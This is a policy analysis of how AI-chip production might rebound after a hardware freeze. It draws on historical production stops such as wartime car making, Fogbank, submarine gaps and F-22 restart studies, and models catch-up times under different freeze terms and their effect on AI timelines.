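AI Impacts offers three explanations for finding so little catch-up growth. First, rules tend to persist. Supporters of a temporary ban are still around when it is due to end, and the industry that opposes it has less money than before. Even when a ban ends, some restrictions often stay. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Second, bans drive away investors and skilled people,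 and the skilled people take longer to return. Third, a pause may reduce demand for the inputs that were supposed to keep improving. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers were unaffected when record attempts stopped, but AI accounts for nearly all the demand for HBM and CoWoS packaging.

The survey is limited here mainly because it looked for pauses in which an important input kept improving, whereas a hardware freeze stops the input itself. It therefore applies best to a production halt during which research continues, when new chip designs could be the improving input, as the jet engine was. It is much less informative about how soon idle factories would regain their old output. It also doesn't count the pauses imposed from outside, so the one partial catch-up could be one case out of five or one out of fifty.

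### Stops with similar work to do

American carmakers built their last civilian cars in February 1942 and were allowed to start again in July 1945. During the ban, they made tanks, armored cars, trucks and aircraft engines in the same factories. They stored much of the machinery they did not need and kept their 1942 designs. Ford finished its first postwar car within days of the ban ending, and most of the cars the industry sold in 1946 were 1942 models with small changes.

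Returning to full output took much longer than making the first car:

| Year | American passenger cars made (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1929 (prewar record) | 4.5 |
| 1941 | 3.8 |
| 1946 | 2.1 |
| 1947 | 3.6 |
| 1948 | 3.9 |
| 1949 | 5.1 |
| 1950 | 6.7 |

US car output did not exceed its 1941 level until 1948. Lost know-how seems to have had little to do with the delay. A strike closed General Motors for almost four months from November 1945, steelworkers struck in early 1946, and steel stayed scarce for years. Demand was strong, since the number of cars on the road had fallen by about four million during the war and households had savings to spend.

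Car output grew by about a third a year between 1946 and 1950, which is clear catch-up growth. But the prewar trend was easy to catch up with, because carmakers had made fewer cars in 1941 than in 1929. Cumulative production took longer to recover than annual output. If the industry would otherwise have made 3.8 million cars a year, it did not make up the lost production until about 1956.

Logic fabs would be in a similar position if the freeze covered only AI chips, since they would still have phone and laptop processors to make. They could also restart with a chip they had already made, as carmakers did with their 1942 models.

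The treaties that limited battleships are a closer legal parallel to a hardware freeze. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and a second treaty extended the stop to the end of 1936 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The United States started its next battleship, the *North Carolina*, in October 1937 and put it into service three and a half years later, about as long as its last battleships before the treaty had taken. It put nine more into service by 1944.

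American yards had spent the intervening years building cruisers and aircraft carriers and modernizing old battleships, so they could still build large warships. Suppliers were a bigger problem, especially in Britain, where makers of heavy armor and gun mountings had shrunk for lack of orders and the navy had to buy some armor from Czechoslovakia. The yards were like fabs that would still have phone chips to make during a freeze, and the armor makers were like the suppliers of HBM bonding machines. But rearmament and then war made governments willing to pay almost anything for speed, and AI companies might not have that much money after a freeze.

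### Stops that broke up teams

Nuclear power is AI Impacts' example of an industry where almost nobody expects a return to trend. American reactors were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation reversed the decline. Advocates of looser rules hope construction costs could fall by a factor of ten, back to their 1960s level. If costs returned to where the old trend would have taken them by now, reactors would be about a million times cheaper. The example shows that people don't apply the overhang argument consistently, but it is poor evidence about recovery because the trend comes from only four years of data, 1963 to 1966, and AI Impacts agrees that it probably would not have lasted.

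American companies began building almost no new nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, when work started on two at the Vogtle site in Georgia and two in South Carolina. The owners of Vogtle expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, and the project cost more than $30 billion. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

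Some of this delay would probably have happened without a stop. Vogtle used a new design, the AP1000, and builders started before engineers had finished all the details. China began building an AP1000 at Sanmen in 2009, during a boom in reactor construction, and it took more than nine years instead of the planned four or five. Vogtle's first reactor took a little over ten. If the Chinese project is a fair comparison, the new design accounts for more of the delay than lost experience does. Lost experience may have contributed more to the cost than to the delay.

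Finishing the Watts Bar 2 nuclear reactor in Tennessee is a closer parallel to restarting work on a half-built fab. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, stopped building the reactor in 1985 and resumed in 2007, when it considered the reactor about 60 percent complete. During the pause, workers had taken parts for use in other plants. The company expected to finish in about five years for $2.5 billion, but the work took nine years and cost $4.7 billion.

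American companies ran about 100 reactors throughout this period, so operating skills survived while construction skills faded. An output cap on AI chips could have a milder version of this effect. Fab operators would stay in practice, but the crews that build clean rooms and install new lines would have much less work. The comparison is imperfect, because fabs for phone chips and memory would still need some construction, and no one is proposing a cap lasting 35 years. Demand also differed, because electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had expected after the 1970s and gas plants were often cheaper, so few companies wanted new reactors badly enough to keep the builders in business.

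Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, closed the production line in the early 1990s and later dismantled everything except a pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the weapons, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, an old warhead. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US government's auditor, NNSA had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left.

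NNSA planned to build a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process, and to experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime. It also considered an easier substitute for Fogbank but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The new plant opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules, and NNSA stopped funding the pilot work in 2003 because it lacked money. When the work resumed the next year, engineers learned that certain techniques had a large effect on quality.

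In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It put its laboratories and factories on an emergency program called Code Blue, but the first refurbished warhead still came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Less than a third of that went to fixing Fogbank production. The rest paid for developing a substitute after all and for keeping the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

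In a reply that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denies having lost the recipe and blames the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex new plant, though it concedes that losing experienced staff made this harder. The Center, a research group that favors arms control, argues that the audit shows bad management rather than missing expertise. The timing partly supports this, since GAO notes that the plant's late opening matches the delay to the warhead almost exactly. NNSA says it has made Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about two years after the plant opened, so relearning the process took roughly as long as NNSA had allowed.

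One detail does point to lost knowledge that better records might not have saved. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The workers had never known that the impurity mattered, and a modern cleaning step removed it. Chipmakers could have the same problem if, during a freeze, a supplier changed how it purified a chemical. But their production records should make the cause easier to find. They would also be restarting after a few years rather than fifteen or more, usually in a plant that still existed.

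Britain's gap in submarine building was shorter but did more visible damage. The Barrow shipyard began the last Vanguard-class submarine in 1993 and did not begin HMS *Astute*, the first of the next class, until 2001. The yard was still finishing the older boats for much of that time, but designers and the trades that do the early construction work had little to do. Employment at the yard fell from about 14,000 in 1990 to under 6,000 in 1995.

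The *Astute* joined the navy in 2010, about five years late, and the first three boats went more than £1 billion over budget. As with Vogtle, the gap coincided with other changes. The Ministry of Defence had made the contractor responsible for the design, and engineers were using three-dimensional computer models for a British submarine for the first time. They struggled until designers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, came to help in 2003. After a worldwide freeze, a struggling chipmaker would have no practiced team to ask for help.

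Britain has not returned to its earlier pace of submarine building. In the 1980s, each Trafalgar-class submarine took four to five years from laying the keel to entering service. The *Astute* took more than nine, and later boats of its class took nine to twelve. The newer boats are larger and more complex, and the Ministry of Defence sometimes slowed the work to reduce short-term spending. Low volume also slowed relearning. A yard that finishes a submarine every few years has few chances to correct a mistake, whereas a fab can try a correction on another batch of wafers the same week, even if the final results take months.

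### Restarting aircraft lines

Aircraft makers have restarted production often enough to allow comparisons. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a report for RAND, a research organization that advises the US military, covers seven lines that closed and reopened, including those for the C-5 cargo plane and the U-2 spy plane, and several proposed restarts. For large aircraft, the first delivery came on average about three years after the new contract, one or two years faster than in the original program. Most of the three years was the normal wait for parts that take years to order and make.

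Some know-how survived when aircraft production stopped and restarted. The first aircraft after a restart needed about half as much production labor as the first one ever built. The typical line restarted at the labor level it had originally reached by about its eleventh aircraft. Labor per aircraft then fell more slowly, at an average learning rate of 12 percent compared with 20 percent in the original programs, possibly because the easiest improvements were already in place.

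These averages imply a slow recovery. A line that had built 100 aircraft would restart with about 2.3 times as much labor per aircraft as the last one had needed, and would have to build about 90 more to get labor back to its old level. If the same held for AI chips, whose numbers have been growing about 1.6-fold a year, the industry would need more than two years of production at its old rate to regain its old unit cost. Chipmakers should recover faster, because much of what they have learned is in machine settings.

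The length of the gap made little difference to labor per aircraft. Contractors at a workshop that Birkler describes agreed that most of the loss of know-how happens in the first year or two, and little after that. This contradicts forgetting models that remove a fixed percentage of experience every month, and suggests a four-year freeze might not do much more damage to know-how than a two-year one. Longer gaps did raise the one-time cost of restarting. But the evidence comes from companies that were busy with other aircraft, and Birkler warns that restarts could be much harder if a whole industry declined and its skilled workers scattered.

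Production of the F-22, a stealth fighter, never restarted, but the option has been well studied. Before production ended, the US Air Force asked RAND to estimate the cost of stopping for two years and then building 75 more, compared with carrying on at 20 a year or slowing to five a year for three years. RAND assumed that the contractors would store the tools and keep about 100 specialists during the gap, then build five aircraft in the first year, ten in the second and 20 a year from the third.

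| Option | Cost of 75 more aircraft (2008 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Continue at 20 a year | $13 billion |
| Slow to five a year, then speed up | $16 billion |
| Stop for two years, then restart | $17 billion |

Closing and reopening the line would account for only about $430 million of the extra $4 billion. Nearly all the rest would come from making aircraft less efficiently and paying for support over more years. Slowing down would be almost as expensive as stopping, because the Air Force would pay for a full production line that built very few aircraft.

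RAND expected a line restarted after a two-year stop to regain most of its lost know-how within three years. The slowed line and the restarted one would each receive orders for five aircraft in 2012, ten in 2013, and 20 in each of the next two years, so the difference in their costs mostly reflects lost experience. In RAND's middle estimate, the restarted line's aircraft and engines would cost 108 percent more than the slowed line's in 2012, 40 percent more in 2013, 17 percent more in 2014 and 7 percent more in 2015.

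RAND (2008) listed several reasons to treat the estimate as an approximation. It relies on averages from older and simpler aircraft, no one had restarted production of a comparable fighter, and the assessment of suppliers depended on the main contractors' opinions. Those contractors thought that about a fifth of their suppliers had at least an even chance of being unavailable after two years. They expected only about 2 percent to leave the business, and worried more that suppliers would no longer have the right workers, processes or facilities.

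About 63 percent of the F-22's suppliers also worked on the F-35, a newer fighter. That would keep them in business during a gap in F-22 production, but they might give the F-35 the workers and floor space that the F-22 would need when production restarted. Similarly, if phone companies signed long contracts for 3 nm wafers during a freeze on AI chips, the fabs would be in excellent condition but have little free capacity for AI chips when the freeze ended.

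A later estimate was far higher. In 2016, about five years after the last F-22 left the line, the Air Force studied building 194 more. *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret* (Rogoway and Trevithick, 2018) reports that the Air Force expected to spend $9.9 billion over five years before production could resume. Only $228 million of this was for refurbishing tools, about 95 percent of which had survived. Redesigning four subsystems would cost $5.8 billion, partly because nobody made the radar or engine any longer. The original factory space was also gone or in use for other aircraft.

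The two estimates are not directly comparable because the later one covers more aircraft and includes new designs. Rogoway and Trevithick also find the start-up costs suspiciously high and think the Air Force had probably made up its mind beforehand. Still, it makes sense that obsolete parts become a bigger problem as a gap gets longer. Fabs would face the same problem with spare parts for their machines.

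Preserving tools is cheap by comparison. Graser, Brancato and colleagues (2011) found in *Retaining F-22A Tooling* that the Air Force could keep all the tools made specially for the F-22 for a one-time extra cost of $17 million, plus a very small yearly amount. Birkler reports that Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money to store tools for the B-1 bomber after the government canceled it, and estimated that this later saved about $1 billion. Even if the true savings were a tenth of that, they would have justified the storage. Most companies have little reason to do the same unless a government pays them or they expect to restart.

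### Why some recovered faster

| Stop | Length | What survived | Time to regain output | Return to earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | 3.5 years | Factories, workers and designs | About 3 years | Yes, but the trend was flat |
| American reactors | About 35 years between most new starts | Operators, but few builders | Not regained | No |
| Fogbank | More than 15 years | Pilot plant and a few records | About 2 years from opening a new plant to usable material | Unknown, as output is secret |
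| British submarines | 8 years between starts | Shipyard and part of its workforce | 9 years to the first boat; old pace not regained | No |
| F-22 (estimate) | 2 years | Tools, suppliers and about 100 specialists | 2 years from the first new order to 20 a year | Output yes; costs nearly |

Several of these cases are well known because they went badly. Fogbank and the *Astute* became warnings about lost skills, and auditors rarely report on factories that reopen without trouble. Birkler notes that American plants often stop and restart production of small munitions. Those restarts have problems too. Machines break down after long idle periods despite regular maintenance, and for some shells, nobody who had run the line was still available. But these restarts are routine, and few people outside the plants hear of them.

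The aircraft study has the opposite bias. Governments and companies restart a line only when it looks practical, so the data leave out lines that were beyond saving. The true average for a large, complex industry is probably between the aircraft restarts and the famous failures.

The amount of related work an industry kept doing during its stop seems to explain its recovery better than anything else. Carmakers and American shipyards had plenty, and their first new products came about as fast as before. Britain's submarine designers and America's reactor builders had much less. This suggests that parts of chipmaking would recover very differently. After a freeze on AI chips, logic fabs should recover like the car factories, while HBM and packaging lines could be closer to the F-22, with intact tools but teams that had been doing other work. A full shutdown of the leading edge would leave the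 logic fabs without related work too.

The length of the stop also matters, though perhaps less because people gradually forget than because workers retire, parts become obsolete and buildings are reused. These were serious problems for Fogbank after more than fifteen years and for the F-22 after about five. Most proposals for a hardware freeze involve shorter stops, closer to the three and a half years that carmakers spent on war work. But chip technology changes faster than aircraft technology, so a fab's equipment might become as outdated in five years as an aircraft plant's would over a longer stop.

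Chipmaking combines the high volume of cars with a complexity closer to that of submarines or stealth fighters. High volume should help engineers find faults, though less at first, when they are still trying to get the first good wafers out of machines that have sat idle. The *Astute* and Vogtle projects were also harder because their designs were new, while carmakers reopened with old ones. That is another reason for chipmakers to restart with a familiar chip and add new designs later.

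AI chip production would probably recover more like car production than reactor construction, because demand would be strong. Families had waited years for a new car, and carmakers could expect to sell everything they made, so they had good reason to expand beyond their prewar capacity. Reactor builders couldn't count on that kind of demand. Chipmakers might not be able to either if customers feared another freeze, or if governments kept some restrictions, as AI Impacts expects them to.

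After 1945, carmakers took about three years to regain their old output, even though they had busy factories, familiar designs and eager buyers. Their output then grew by about a third a year. AI computing power has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a chip industry that recovered as carmakers did would regain its old output but fall further behind its old trend every year. To do better, it would need a reserve that carmakers did not have in 1945, such as finished designs for much more powerful chips.

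## How the length and terms of a freeze change the answer

Two freezes of the same length could lead to very different rebounds. Designers can finish better chips during a freeze only if the rules permit research, and idle lines can restart quickly only if someone has paid to maintain them. The newest proposal would keep part of the industry operating throughout the freeze.

### The hardwired pause

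In November 2026 Krueger proposed a "hardwired" pause, drawing on a paper he had written with a team of 26 researchers. Factories would switch from chips that can train AI models to "inference-only" chips, which can only run finished models, for example to answer a user's question. Today's AI chips can train or run any model, but the new ones could run only approved models, so anyone who stole or smuggled them couldn't use them to build a better model. The new chips would also replace the ones already in use. Krueger's team estimates that governments could find and control more than 99.9 percent of the existing chips.

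Krueger's earlier plan was to dismantle the factories. The hardwired pause would have them make a different product instead, which is much better for a later restart.

One way to build such a chip is to fix a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in the circuits. The Next Platform (2026) reported that the startup Taalas does this with read-only memory and SRAM and uses no HBM. Taalas had 25 employees and had spent only $30 million on research and development by its launch. It says it changes just two layers of the chip for each new model and can ship about two months after receiving the weights. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a similar chip, evaluated for a 5 nm process. It stores the weights in the upper layers of metal wiring, so every version can share EUV masks.

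Chips like these would keep advanced logic fabs busy. AI takes roughly 31 percent of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) cites Positron AI for the two-thirds figure, but the company sells inference servers and so has an interest in it. If inference also needs two-thirds of AI's wafers, a hardwired pause would idle only about 10 percent of advanced wafer capacity. The idle share could be higher, because a chip that does one job should need less silicon. In the first years, though, fabs would also be making replacements for millions of existing chips.

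Memory and packaging would do much worse. A chip without HBM needs no memory stacking and very little CoWoS packaging. Positron's servers use ordinary memory, so they wouldn't keep those lines busy either. The hardwired pause would therefore give the most work to the logic fabs, which phone and laptop chips would keep running anyway, and the least to the stacking and packaging lines that a freeze on AI chips puts at risk.

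Governments could instead allow ordinary AI chips and check how people use them, which would let HBM and packaging lines stay open. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes methods such as rerunning a sample of a data center's work to confirm that it came from a permitted model. But a chip that inspectors only monitor can go back to training as soon as they leave, and Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into this kind of checking.

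Replacing existing chips would also eliminate the stock of hardware that can train models. At the 2025 rate of about 13 million H100-equivalents a year, factories would need only a year and a half to remake the stock that existed at the end of 2025.

### Research and upkeep

Draft agreements differ on what engineers could do during a freeze. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop dangerous AI research through legal prohibitions and inspection, and would also limit research on chips and chipmaking. Harpaz would halt only production and sales, so engineers could keep improving chip designs. If output grows fourfold a year after the restart, each doubling of performance that designers have in reserve would bring output back to a trend line of 2.5-fold annual growth about 18 months sooner.

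Each year gained or lost through upkeep matters even more. A fab left cold might take one or two years longer to restart than one kept warm, and at the same growth rates, each extra year of delay adds about three years to the catch-up time. Requiring owners to maintain their plants would cost them not much more than 1 percent of each plant's price a year.

Such a rule would need someone to supervise the plants. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would let only the countries in the treaty own or operate certain AI chips and chip factories, under international supervision. Those terms could allow plants to be maintained, and perhaps a small pilot line to run.

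A plant that can restart quickly after a freeze ends can also restart quickly while the freeze is still in force. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that stopping the production of new AI chips would be simple, and governments would have little reason to do more than that if they trusted each other. Without that trust, they might insist on removing key machines, and would then have to accept a restart that took years.

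### Lifting a freeze at once or in steps

In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Harpaz answers the overhang argument by pointing out that governments controlling the supply chain could let production grow in small, controlled steps instead of lifting the freeze all at once.

The catch-up formula can treat a freeze that is lifted in steps as either a longer restart lag or a limit on growth. Suppose that after a three-year freeze, governments allow a quarter of the old output in the first year and half in the second, then remove all limits. Output regains its old level after two years instead of one. If it then quadruples every year, it returns to a trend of 2.5-fold annual growth almost 12 years after the freeze ends, compared with 8.8 years if all limits had ended at once. A lasting limit on growth has a stronger effect. If governments let output no more than double each year, it falls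 further behind that trend for as long as the limit lasts.

The first step would slow chipmakers little, since HBM and packaging lines would need most of a year to restart anyway. A published schedule might even help, because suppliers could anticipate orders and fabs would have time to raise yields on a familiar chip before they needed large volumes.

Harpaz gives a rough list of conditions for resuming but no schedule. Researchers would have to understand the inner workings of models well enough to make guarantees about their behavior, and find a way to stop users from stripping safety training out of published models. Countries would also need agreements with monitoring and enforcement. Harpaz admits to being much less sure of these conditions than of the need to stop. Nobody can say when researchers and countries will meet conditions like these, so a toolmaker deciding whether to keep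 its HBM team would have no date to plan for.

Governments might also find it hard to keep to small steps. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's AI companies stopped advancing. If a rival stayed outside the freeze, pressure to lift the freeze would build within months. If all the main chipmaking countries took part, the greater danger to a full rebound would be that some restrictions outlived the freeze, as AI Impacts found had happened after bans in other industries.

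A middle option would let different uses resume at different times. According to Lui, the plan AI 2040 would begin with checks that chips run only permitted models and add verified training later. If chipmaking resumed in the same order, starting with chips for running permitted models, and those chips used HBM, the memory and packaging lines would be running again before anyone could legally train a larger model.

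### Whether investors would pay for new plants

Buyers would probably take every chip that existing plants could make, because they were short of chips before any freeze. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, 2026) describes severe bottlenecks in the supply chain. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. Early in the year, Harpaz cited a projection of just over $500 billion for the largest cloud companies.

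Some of this spending would create demand that outlasted a freeze. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years. A freeze would stop chip deliveries, but many of the leases would keep running, so companies would be paying for data centers they couldn't fill. They would have a strong reason to buy chips as soon as the law allowed.

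It is less clear whether they would still have the money. Harpaz expects a halt in 2026 to cause a severe stock market correction and probably a recession. Seven large technology companies made up 34 percent of the S&P 500's value early that year. Lenders and shareholders who had lost money on AI would be harder to persuade to fund it again.

Building a new plant takes more confidence than placing new orders, because a plant takes years to pay for itself. Suppose a $20 billion plant has to earn a return of 10 percent a year over ten years, which requires about $3.3 billion a year after running costs. If investors think there is a 5 percent chance each year that another freeze will end this income for good, the required income rises to $4.1 billion a year. At a 10 percent chance, it rises to $5.1 billion, 58 percent more than without the risk.

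In a shortage like that of 2026, chipmakers might well earn that much. But the risk would fall mostly on HBM stacking and packaging lines, because logic fabs could switch to phone chips if governments imposed a second freeze. Fear of another freeze would therefore raise the cost of stacking and packaging capacity, which was the scarcest.

Large customers could take on some of this risk by paying in advance, as Intel, TSMC and Samsung did for ASML's research in 2012. Governments could promise compensation for any future freeze. Without such help, the most likely pattern is a rush to buy the output of existing lines, then slower growth once those lines are full. Output might grow much faster than its old trend for a year or two, but not for the five or ten years that a complete catch-up could take.

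### Freezes of one, three and ten years

Most proposals involve stops of a few years, but some advocates of slowing AI want much longer ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. A ten-year freeze is therefore worth considering, even though there is little evidence about its effects.

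The scenarios use two sets of terms. In the mild freeze, governments ban only AI chips, research continues, and owners keep their idle HBM and packaging lines warm. In the full shutdown, every leading-edge plant goes cold and research stops.

| Input | AI chips only, research continues | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Restart lag after 1 year | 7–12 months | 12–18 months |
| Restart lag after 3 years | 7–12 months | 18 months–3 years |
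| Restart lag after 10 years | 1–3 years | 5–10 years |
| Head start from finished designs, per year of freeze | 0.34–0.68 doublings | None |
| Growth of output in the rebound | 3–4× a year | 3–4× a year |

The restart lags after a three-year freeze come from the estimates for warm and cold fabs, and those after a one-year freeze assume less damage to cold fabs. After ten years, many engineers would have retired and some toolmakers would have closed. The range for the full shutdown runs from the time needed to build and fill a new fab to the decade a country starting from little might need. All these lags include the time to restore yields, so the calculation makes no separate deduction for lost know-how.

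The upper figure for finished designs assumes that performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year on paper, and the lower figure assumes half as many doublings over the same period. Growth in the rebound would be threefold if CoWoS capacity rose almost 90 percent, as it did in its best recent year, and chips improved at their usual rate. Fourfold growth has no precedent at the industry's present size.

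Output without a freeze could also grow at very different rates. One column below assumes that it would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The other assumes that the number of chips would have stopped growing while their performance rose 1.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the fall in the price of computing power at 30 percent a year. At that rate, flat spending would buy about 1.4 times as much computing power each year, close to the slower trend.

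For a ten-year freeze, only the slower trend makes sense. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for ten years would require making about 87 times as many chips a year, even after allowing for improvements in the chips. At today's cost per chip, that many would cost most of the world's economic output.

The results are illustrations of how the terms interact, not forecasts.

| Freeze | Years after the freeze to regain an output trend of 2.5× a year | Years to regain an output trend of 1.6× a year | Delay of the next node, in years |
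|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips only, 1 year | 2.7–9.8 | 0.9–2.1 | 0–0.3 |
| AI chips only, 3 years | 4.6–17 | 0.9–2.9 | 0–0.9 |
| AI chips only, 10 years | – | 1.5–9 | 0–3 |
| Full shutdown, 1 year | 4.9–14 | 2–3.4 | 1–2.5 |
| Full shutdown, 3 years | 10–33 | 3.8–7.5 | 3–6 |
| Full shutdown, 10 years | – | 13–25 | 10–20 |

The longest times in the first column mean only that output would still be below trend when the trend itself slowed. The money to sustain 2.5-fold growth would run out well before those times had passed.

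The results depend most on the gap between the rebound rate and the trend. In the most favorable case for a three-year freeze on AI chips, catching up with the faster trend takes 4.6 years. Slowing the rebound alone from fourfold to threefold growth raises that to about 11 years, while slowing only the trend, to 1.6-fold growth, cuts it to 0.9. Halving the head start from new designs instead gives 6.1 years, and lengthening only the restart lag, to a full year, gives 5.8.

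After a ten-year full shutdown, by contrast, the condition of plants, suppliers and teams matters more than how fast they could grow later. If the restart took ten years instead of five, the time to regain the slower trend would rise from 13 years to 20. Slowing the rebound to threefold growth would raise it from 13 years to only 16.

In the mild freeze, phone and laptop chips would still pay for new nodes, and the upper node estimates assume that progress falls by 31 percent, in proportion to the lost wafers. In the full shutdown, the lower estimates assume that engineers resume research at their old speed the day the freeze ends, while the upper ones assume they can't start until the plants are back to normal. Extra spending might shorten these delays, but no recent attempt to catch up on nodes has clearly been faster than the original development.

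A hardwired pause would be close to the mild freeze in the table. Logic fabs would be busier than in the mild freeze, but HBM and packaging lines would be just as idle, and they would determine when AI chip output recovered.

### What the rebound would mean for AI

More chips speed up AI progress partly by letting researchers run more experiments. In spring 2026, a run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model simulated what would happen if the computing power for experiments and training stopped growing. One of the model's milestones is an "automated coder," an AI that can do all of software engineering.

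| Growth of computing power | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

In the model, ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. Roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from computing power and the rest from people. A freeze in 2027 would remove most of that growth while the milestone is still years away. By 2029 companies have accumulated far more hardware and are about a year from the milestone, so a freeze then would delay it much less.

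The run has no rebound because growth stops permanently, but a crude calculation shows what a temporary freeze might do. From 2027, the remaining work on the automated coder takes about three years if computing power keeps growing and twelve if it stays flat. If a three-year production halt and a year of restarting kept computing power flat until 2031, researchers would complete about a third of the work by then. They would need two more years at the normal pace to finish, which puts the automated coder in about 2033, three years late, compared with nine under a permanent freeze. If production had returned to trend as soon as the freeze ended, the date would be around early 2032. On these numbers, the delay depends far more on whether growth resumes than on how quickly it does.

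A halt in chipmaking would also affect AI companies more slowly than it does in the run. They could rent chips from others or shift their own from serving customers to research. Their methods would also keep improving. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of AI inference falls about 40-fold a year, far more than cheaper hardware can explain.

The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives the unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, a freeze starting in 2027 would be more like the run's 2029 case than its 2027 case. It would delay the automated coder by about a year and mostly stretch out the period that follows. A three-year freeze would end partway through that period. New chips would arrive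 when AI was already doing much of the research, and a fast rebound could shorten the last stage considerably.

AI companies could achieve a similar delay without restricting chip factories. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 percent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would add a year before the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research rapidly accelerates itself. They think a year is probably not enough and want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

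A limit on the share of computing power used for capabilities research would leave chipmaking intact, but it could end far more suddenly than a production halt. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research before the limit. Once the limit ended, the company could return to that share within days, a fourfold jump, and it would own more chips than before. After a production halt, the first new chips would take at least five to six months to make, and regaining the old output would take longer, so governments would have advance notice of the new hardware.
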